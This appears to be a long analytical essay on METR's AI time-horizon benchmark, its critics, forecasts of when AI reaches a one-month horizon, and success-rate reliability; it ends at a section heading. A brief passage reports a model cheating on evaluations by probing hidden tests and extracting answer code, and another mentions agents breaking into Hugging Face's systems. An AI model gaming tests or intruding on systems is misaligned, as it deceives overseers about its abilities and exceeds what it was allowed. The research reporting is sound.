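Some critics think an AI could reach a one-month horizon on a benchmark without changing the economy much or being able to cause catastrophic harm. One group thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Another gives the scores little weight because it thinks organizations, laws and the physical world slow the effects of any ability. A third, mostly economists, thinks the work AI can't do will limit the value of the work it can do. Evidence against one of these objections may not weaken the other two.

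### A biased sample of work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks have a selection bias. Because a program has to score the results, evaluators favor clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even in computer science.

This bias can be large even if evaluators measure carefully. Suppose half of a programmer's tasks have answers that a program can check, and an AI succeeds at 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. The AI would score 90% on a benchmark of checkable tasks, but its success rate on the whole job would be 55%. The bias is probably worse for long tasks, because someone has to specify what a good result looks like before a month-long project can go into a benchmark, and working that out is a large part of many such projects.

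Training may widen the gap, because the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. Much of developers' recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

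METR's November 2026 update gives this argument some support. METR added tasks that require judgment, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites an older result that also supports the argument, which is that no model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now far out of date, though. Witkin also concludes that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark, a much stronger claim than Naam's. Naam thinks AI is impressive but far less capable on real work than the charts imply, partly on the basis of data from inside OpenAI and Google.

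### Slow organizations

Even a perfect benchmark would measure only what an AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that ability is only the start of a long process. Companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to change how they work, and firms and laws often have to change too. Each step takes time, even if the methods improve quickly.

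Their main precedent is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity still hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

Mistakes slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Developers can't always find such faults quickly in a simulation. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, learned chess in a few hours by playing against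 itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to limit how much the cars learned from mistakes on real roads.

If this is right, no horizon is a turning point, including one month. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that no particular level of capability will unlock AI's economic potential, because the potential is already there. He expects the obstacles to fall over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving.

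This is a claim about speed, which its proponents have made clearer over time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think human and organizational change will set the pace, but they want to shorten the delays. For example, they ask how drug testing could become faster instead of simply accepting that clinical trials are slow. Narayanan has also qualified the argument. The 2025 essay said it would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, but in July 2026 he said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He still didn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work.

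### The last tenth of the job

Economists who study bottlenecks make a different argument, which would hold even if every organization adopted AI tomorrow. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The remaining hour still takes an hour, so the job goes ten times faster and no more, however good the AI becomes at its own part. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

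$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

With *a* = 0.9, an AI that is ten times faster at its share of the work speeds up the whole job 5.3 times, and an infinitely fast one speeds it up ten times. Automating half of the remaining tenth of the work would raise that limit to 20 times. Once AI is fast at its share, most of the further gain comes from automating tasks it can't yet do.

In software engineering, for example, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If coding took no time, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times faster. He adds that the other two-thirds may be growing as code becomes easier to produce.

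The same reasoning applies to whole economies when one kind of work is a poor substitute for another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a result by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. The paper argues that the last weak link will be checking the AI's work, so even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee limits the overall speed. AI research could also have weak links. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shortage of human labor, computing power or data could hold it back, depending on how well the other inputs can replace the scarce one.

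Even so, a tenfold increase in the output of the whole economy, as in the example, would be an enormous change. It would mean growth of about 6% a year for 40 years, or about 26% a year for ten. The argument implies small effects only if AI can do a small share of the work. If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 5% of all working time, output would rise by at most about 5%. METR's forecast covers software and research tasks, so the economic effect depends mainly on how much other work an AI with a one-month horizon could do.

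### Would attackers face the same obstacles?

All three arguments also apply to harm, though not equally well. METR's tasks have no opponents and rarely punish a single mistake, so they leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. METR also says, in a list that Witkin quotes, that few of its tasks involve scarce resources, whereas an attacker who spoils a rare material may be unable to replace it. A benchmark without these difficulties tends to overstate how dangerous a system is.

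But the argument from biased samples is weaker for hacking than for most office work. An attacker can easily check whether a stolen password works, so parts of a break-in resemble benchmark tasks more closely than managing a project does. The argument applies better to biological weapons, where results may take weeks to appear and an attacker may not be able to test a weapon safely.

The bottleneck argument is also strongest for biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how that people rarely write down, and that governments can act on these requirements directly, for instance by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These obstacles would remain even if an AI did all the reading and planning.

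The tenfold ceiling limits how much faster the work goes, but a catastrophe may need to happen only once. AI has to get past bottlenecks at millions of firms to transform the economy, whereas a single group that already has a laboratory and trained staff may need only the knowledge that AI supplies to cause a catastrophe.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the argument from slow organizations is weakest when applied to harm. An attacker doesn't have to satisfy customers or regulators, or wait for a company to change how it works. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They note that automated tools, free for anyone to download, have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

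Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition, though. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites, and the two think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI. These defenders are slow to adopt new technology. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about slow adoption, some harm may come well before most of the economic benefits, which supports the view that danger comes first.

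They also expect AI that acts against its developers' wishes to misbehave in minor roles first, so nobody would trust it with important decisions. This argument applies to AI that needs permission to act, but not to AI that breaks in, like the agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without the company having chosen to deploy them.

### Delay or limit?

People who trust the trend reply that most of these obstacles only buy time. In a passage Witkin quotes, METR says that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead, in under a decade, to AI agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. If horizons on real work are *k* times shorter than on benchmarks but double equally often, they reach any given length later by

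$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 k$$

where *D* is the doubling time. A tenfold gap costs about 13 months if horizons double every four months, and 23 months if they double every seven. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, at an 80% success rate. Even that gap would cost only 20 or 35 months.

The trend on benchmarks has held up. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best models had reached roughly 40 hours by November. ErnestScribbler found that different ways of handling uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, even though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

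None of this shows that horizons on real work double as often as benchmark horizons do. Naam thinks the gap is growing, as do Kapoor and colleagues. If real-work horizons stopped growing altogether, the gap would be a limit rather than a delay. If they doubled only once a year, a 33-fold gap would take about five years to close, a delay long enough to make a one-month benchmark horizon a poor guide to timing.

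The failure of an earlier prediction gives some reason to doubt claims of permanent limits. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recalls the prediction that computers would do relatively well only at problems for which people could specify what counts as success. Deep learning, in which systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, proved it wrong. Epoch AI adds that clear criteria can still matter because they make it easier to improve a model through reinforcement learning. The kind of bias Naam describes therefore has a plausible cause today.

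In economic theory, a permanent limit requires a strong assumption. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labor remains necessary when computing power is unlimited only if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. With limited computing power, a large but finite cost can be enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Narayanan points out that chaos makes it impossible to predict the exact weather a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, with people already close to the best possible performance. But he doesn't think such limits will prevent AI from transforming the economy over the next few decades.

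Evaluators could look for a limit by giving the same open-ended tasks to successive generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this with research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If later models improve on these tasks a year or two after they improve on checkable ones, the obstacle only delays progress. Several generations that improved only on checkable tasks would be much better evidence of a limit.

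Different evidence would test the other two arguments. If old habits slow AI down, new firms that build their work around it should pull far ahead of established ones. If they don't, the obstacle is probably something else. Bottlenecks should show up in prices, because work that AI can't do becomes more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper. A rise in pay for that work would suggest a limit if it lasted for decades, but only a delay if it ended when AI learned to do the work. For cyberattacks, a more useful measure would be how long schools and hospitals take to fix a flaw once AI can find it, since any delay gives attackers more time.

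## Can the measurements support a forecast of month-long tasks?

When an AI will reach a one-month horizon depends on the current length of horizons and how fast they are growing. METR has good evidence that horizons are growing quickly, much weaker evidence about their exact length, and almost none about tasks as long as a month.

### A trend that got steeper

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The revision left the long-run doubling time almost unchanged but made recent growth look faster.

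| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, with old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the faster growth comes from the new tasks. With them, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But growth also sped up on the original tasks, so the new ones can't explain all of it.

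By February METR was running out of hard tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a system can do most of the hardest tasks in a test, the test is a poor measure of the system's upper limit. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

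METR published new results on November 20 from a set that included much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks of about a work week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, though models still did worse than people at work requiring judgment. That rate is tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Kinniment and colleagues state in their title that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

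A rough check without a fitted trend line gives a similar growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The best systems reached 40 hours about 21 months later, which is 5.3 doublings at roughly four months each. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about eight hours by November 2026. The reported figure is five times that, and none of the corrections that METR or ErnestScribbler tried is large enough to account for the difference. The speed-up since early 2025 is therefore probably real, at least on tasks of this kind.

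### From a work week to a month

If horizons keep growing at a steady rate, the time until they reach 167 hours is

$$T = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{h}\right)$$

where *h* is the current horizon and *D* is the doubling time. From 40 hours, 167 hours is 2.06 doublings away. That takes 7.4 months at the recent rate and 14.4 months at the old one. Counting from METR's November update, the best systems would reach a one-month horizon in about July 2027 or February 2028.

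Rounding the starting point to "about a work week" matters little. At the recent rate, month-long tasks are 8.9 months away from a starting point of 30 hours and 6.3 months away from one of 50 hours. The dates might also be slightly late, because METR's trend uses model release dates and METR publishes its measurements afterwards.

Earlier forecasts gave later dates. The 2025 paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, which the table below uses, but its discussion section puts the later end at mid-2030. In METR's January note, one of the paper's main authors gave the result simply as 2030. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, used METR's data to ask whether companies will start building software they now buy. They found that horizons had doubled every 129 days since 2023, and they extended both that trend and a slower one.

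| Forecast | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 introduction | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| Malo and colleagues, slower trend | November 2028 |
| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023 | About September 2027 |
| From 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every seven months | About February 2028 |
| From 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | About July 2027 |

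METR's November results can be used to check the two forecasts by Malo and colleagues, who last collected data in October. If task length doubles every 129 days and reaches 167 hours in September 2027, it would have been about 33 hours in late November 2026, which is close to what METR found. If it doubles every seven months and reaches 167 hours in November 2028, it would have been only about 15 hours. The later date therefore looks too late, unless growth slows to well below the seven-month doubling rate or METR's November figure is much too high.

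The growth rate also matters less than it used to, because fewer doublings remain before a one-month horizon. In February 2025 that horizon was more than seven doublings away, so forecasts using the fast and slow rates differed by about 25 months. They now differ by seven months.

Forecasters who know the data well have missed in both directions. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was too low. In March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Growing at the recent rate from 40 hours in late November, horizons would reach only about 52 hours by the new year. A forecast that relies heavily on the latest model can easily be wrong by a factor of two, though at the recent growth rate that is an error of less than four months.

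### What could move the date

METR examined its own method in March 2026 and found several reasonable choices that would have changed the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, most of which would have lowered it. The table converts these effects, and two that ErnestScribbler found, into changes in the forecast date. It assumes the November estimates have errors of similar size, but they may not, because METR has added longer tasks.

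| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Change in date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Change if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the test | Often a factor of two either way | 3.6 months either way | 7 months either way |
| A different curve for success rates | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.2 months later | Up to 4.4 months later |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower | 2.7 months later | 5.2 months later |
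| Random error in human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 1.9 months later, possibly 0 to 4.8 | 3.6 months later, possibly 0 to 9.3 |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | 4.3 months either way | 8.4 months either way |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28 to 47% higher | 1.3 to 2 months earlier | 2.5 to 3.9 months earlier |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important of these. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut the model's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public research engineering problems. It completed one of them in every attempt, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had never completed it. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the research problems. METR suspects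 the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

A large number of attempts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Fithian found that in 83% of cases where an AI tried the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, that would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Evaluators therefore learn much less from eight attempts at one long task than from one attempt at each of eight long tasks.

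METR's curve can also give a model a longer horizon because it failed some easy tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Under the curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task, so a few careless failures make the fitted slope gentler. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the other end, the gentler curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

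Estimates of human time are a more serious problem for long tasks. After the January revision, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but it had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before, and relied on estimates for the rest. It later compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

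Random errors like these tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If METR estimates the lengths of 100 tasks and picks the ten highest, many of those ten will be overestimates. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to its task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and worked backward to what they might have been without any error. The adjusted horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was seven hours and 38 minutes. METR warns against putting much weight on the exact figure because the method extrapolates beyond the data.

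An error that affects every model equally changes the trend's level but not its growth rate. But this error had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting it would also slow the measured growth. Going from one hour to 12 in about a year means doubling every 3.3 months, whereas going to seven hours and 38 minutes means doubling every 4.1 months. A colleague of the main author similarly wrote in METR's January note that consistent errors in estimating long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

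ErnestScribbler found another possible bias, which no one can confirm or rule out from the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish them faster. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they would be for a typical contractor, and the trend would look too slow. Correcting for this would make the forecast date for one-month tasks earlier, while most of METR's corrections make it later.

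Longer tasks also may not get harder for AI in the way that shorter ones did. Even among shorter tasks, Fithian found that difficulty for AI stayed flat between those that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. This mostly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, which had time horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, Fithian's curves almost match METR's, and Fithian doesn't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

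But nobody knows what the relationship looks like beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in that set. If difficulty hardly rises between a week and a month, perhaps because people mostly spend the extra time on routine work, a small improvement in AI could push horizons past 167 hours very quickly. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall at around a week while AI keeps improving at the same pace. Fithian sees no reason to assume that the pattern in shorter tasks will continue. Either pattern might show up in METR's new long tasks, but it would be hard to detect with a few dozen tasks whose lengths are estimated.

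No single error in the table would delay a one-month horizon by a year, but a steep rise in difficulty or a slowdown in AI progress could.

### Will growth speed up or slow down?

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They argue that an AI able to do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length that people can complete, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if AI is going to match people at everything by some date, growth has to become faster than exponential before then.

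METR's January note calls this a good argument, though it depends on what counts as matching people. The people METR timed failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so an AI exactly as good as they were would have a finite horizon by METR's measure. The argument works better for an AI that matches a whole organization, because an organization can replace someone who quits and keep a project going for decades.

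Even if the argument is right, it says only that growth will speed up eventually. It could happen before horizons reach a month or long after. Suppose it starts now, with horizons at 40 hours and the next doubling taking 3.6 months:

| Time for each later doubling | 167 hours (one month) | 2,004 hours (one year) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 7.4 months | 20 months | Never |
| 10% less than the one before | 7.0 months | 16 months | 36 months |
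| 20% less than the one before | 6.6 months | 13 months | 18 months |

Faster-than-exponential growth would bring forward the date of a one-month horizon by less than a month, because only two doublings remain. It would affect the dates of later milestones far more. According to METR's January note, one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

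Past data don't settle which kind of growth this is. METR compared curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. That comparison excluded most of the faster growth of 2025 and 2026, which could reflect either a faster-than-exponential curve or a single change from one exponential to a faster one.

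Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of a one-time change in the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, links it to the faster pace and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. Developers can increase a small budget tenfold fairly easily, but once it makes up much of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does. The rate of 3.6 months in November suggests that any slowdown by then was mild. If growth returns to the old rate, the one-month date moves from mid-2027 to early 2028, still before the start of the range in the 2025 paper.

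### What a one-month horizon would mean

Other criticisms hardly affect the forecast date, but they make it less clear what would have happened by then. Fithian cites one, a 2026 critique by Gregory Lewis, who argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A one-degree rise is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but an extra hour of time horizon does not represent a fixed gain in capability.

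Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. If every hour counted equally, that seven-hour gain would be a bigger advance than everything AI researchers had achieved up to Claude Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Counting doublings instead makes the gain much smaller, at about 1.3 doublings, but nobody has shown that doublings are equal units either.

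Lewis suggests that horizons may be growing exponentially partly because the time a person needs often multiplies when a task gets a little harder. A graduate student might solve in an hour a problem that would take a bright beginner weeks of study, but it would be odd to call the student hundreds of times more capable. On this view, AI ability could be improving steadily while the time people need for the tasks it can do grows exponentially.

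Fithian gave each AI an ability score that wasn't expressed in hours. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. The same results can therefore appear as a straight line or a steeply accelerating curve, depending on the scale, and the data don't determine which scale to use.

This barely affects the forecast date, since a trend can be extended for two more doublings whatever its units mean. It does undermine the idea that a month is special. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, but an AI with a one-month horizon isn't necessarily four times as useful or as dangerous as the best systems of November 2026. The difference could be small, or it could include the one ability an attacker lacked. To find out, evaluators have to test for dangerous capabilities directly.

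An AI's horizon also doesn't show how often it would succeed at tasks much longer than that horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans need. Both curves gave similar horizons and much the same ranking of the models. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of people and problems, not as fixed properties of a model.

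Two curves that agree about the horizon can disagree badly about longer tasks. METR's curve gives a system with a 40-hour horizon about a 23% chance of completing a month-long task. Under exponential decay the chance is

$$2^{-167/40} \approx 5.5\%$$

or about one success in 18 attempts. Someone who worries about attackers making many attempts would want to know which curve is right, and only results on month-long tasks can show it.

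Timing people on month-long tasks will be expensive. METR typically has about four people try each task. A month-long task would therefore take 668 hours of skilled work, and 20 of them would take more than 13,000 hours, over five times as many as METR paid for in its entire 2025 paper. Many of the attempts would probably fail. METR will therefore have to rely mostly on estimated lengths. If those estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, a task that METR lists at 167 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 42 to 668 hours. The best systems might pass the one-month level, by METR's definition, many months before or after anyone announces it.

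The answer will also depend on which month-long tasks evaluators choose. In March 2026 Cotra thought that AI agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some very precisely specified software projects. Agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, though imperfectly, and either job would have taken a person weeks or months. Yet the best model on METR's ordinary tasks had a horizon of about 12 hours. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. By that measure, many software projects that would take one person a month would fall well below the month-long threshold, and AI would reach that threshold later.

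## Is succeeding half the time enough?

An AI with a one-month horizon will still fail half of its month-long tasks. How much that matters depends on whether the user can retry after a failure. Repeated attempts may turn a 50% chance into near certainty, but a user who needs several successes in a row may rarely get them.

### Trying again

If each attempt is independent of the others and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

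$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at one half, five attempts succeed 97% of the time. This is the best case for moderate reliability, and it is too optimistic, because an AI that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. GPT-5, for example, always completed about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its chance of completing a task within five attempts is

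$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1-0.5^5\right) \approx 66\%$$

No number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 67%, because retrying doesn't help with tasks the AI always fails. Each failure also makes it more likely that the task is one of those. After one failure, GPT-5's next attempt would have a one-in-six chance of success, and after two failures, one in ten.

Other AI systems show the same pattern as GPT-5. Across 26 systems, Nguyen and Fithian found far more all-or-nothing results than independent attempts would produce. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that horizons become about 2.3 times shorter if the AI has to succeed in all four of four attempts. They would become about seven times shorter if attempts were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard. AI systems therefore tend to repeat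 their successes as well as their failures, which is useful to anyone who knows in advance which tasks the AI will succeed at.

The 67% ceiling applies to someone who needs one particular task done. This is usually true of a company, and it is also true of a spy who wants to get into one ministry's network. Someone who would be happy with any of five unrelated tasks can try each once, and the chance of at least one success is back to 97%. A criminal who doesn't care which firm pays can do this by moving on to another firm after a failure.

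Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. Picking one of five results at random leaves the chance of success at 50%. Automatic checks can be wrong. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model put code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

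Suppose one failed attempt in ten passes the check anyway. On a task the AI can't do, five attempts would produce at least one false success 41% of the time, and 20 attempts would do so 88% of the time.

### Several successes in a row

If a project has five necessary steps and the AI has a 50% chance at each, it completes all five only 3% of the time. To complete them half the time, it needs an 87% chance at each step.

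If attempts are independent, allowing five attempts at each step before starting the next would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 85%. If each step instead follows GPT-5's pattern of thirds, five attempts per step raise it to only 12%, and unlimited attempts to 13%, because a single step the AI can't do stops the project. A person could rescue most of these projects by doing the steps the AI can't, on average one or two of the five.

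Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to the length of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In Ord's model, an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, so its horizon is like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

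$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *S* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

People's success rates fell more slowly than this. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. The slower decline could also come from mixing more and less able people in one sample.

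In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, which allows the rate to rise or fall, and found that the rate fell for every model. Ord took this to mean that an AI becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

Zhao shows that the data can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. If an AI has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of half its tasks and a 50% chance in each hour of the other half, its overall failure rate is about 26% in the first hour and 1% in the tenth. The rate falls because nearly all the tasks still going by then are easy ones, not because the AI becomes more reliable as it works.

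Comparing repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao did this and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggested that the rate was neither falling nor constant, but only under assumptions that the data can't test. In the newer data, the results differ between tasks whose lengths METR measured by timing people and tasks whose lengths it estimated.

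If the failure rate falls during a month-long project, an AI that gets through the first week will probably finish. If the rate rises, perhaps because early mistakes cause later ones, supervisors would have reason to stop and check the work often.

### What a one-month horizon means at higher success rates

METR's logistic curve can be solved for the task length *t* at which an AI succeeds with any probability *p*, as METR sets out in its March note:

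$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table applies this to an AI with a 50% horizon of 167 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long. It also shows Ord's constant rate and a falling rate. For the falling rate, *t*/*h* in Ord's formula is raised to the power 0.6, a typical value in the reanalysis.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
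| 50% | 167 hours | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 80% | 33 hours | 54 hours | 25 hours |
| 90% | 13 hours | 25 hours | 7 hours |
| 98% | 1.8 hours | 4.9 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% | 48 minutes | 2.4 hours | 9 minutes |

For an employer who needs 99% reliability, the longest task this AI could be trusted with is therefore between nine minutes and 2.4 hours, depending on the curve. The three curves are hard to tell apart near the middle, where most of the evidence is, but very different at the ends. Ord notes that when the curves are fitted to METR's actual results, the falling-rate curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

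Even the 80% figure is uncertain, because the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons varies by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour, closer to a tenth. At a ratio of one-tenth, METR's curve would give an AI with a one-month 50% horizon an 80% horizon of about 17 hours and a 99% horizon of five minutes.

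Some of this gap probably comes from METR's method, because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks as successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Others have argued that METR's 80% horizons are too long. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled how much difficulty varies among tasks that take people the same time. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete 80% of randomly chosen tasks at a length of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in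 the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only tasks of average difficulty, but stood by the general result.

If the ratios between horizons stay fixed, models will become more reliable at tasks of a given length as their horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon would reach a month 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 7.7 doublings after it. Those delays would be eight and 28 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 16 and 54 months if they double every seven. Someone who thinks economic transformation requires 99% reliability on month-long tasks should therefore expect it between late 2029 and mid-2032, even if the 50% horizon reaches a month on schedule.

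### Why 99% is so hard to measure

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In January, it wrote that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. A smaller set might leave out the kind of task the AI fails. Even with 300 tasks, an AI that fails one task in 100 would have about a 5% chance of completing them all.

METR's January 2026 set had fewer than 300 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer. An AI that failed one task in 20 would have a one-in-five chance of a perfect score on those 31.

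Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% are broken in a way that makes success impossible, even a perfect AI scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. For current models, the tasks would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and harder to time people on.

Testing directly whether an AI can do month-long tasks 99% of the time would take far more work. Timing four people on each of 300 such tasks would take about 200,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person. Companies that use AI for millions of small jobs may learn how often it fails at those before evaluators do, but they won't learn much about month-long tasks that way.

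### Which uses need more than half?

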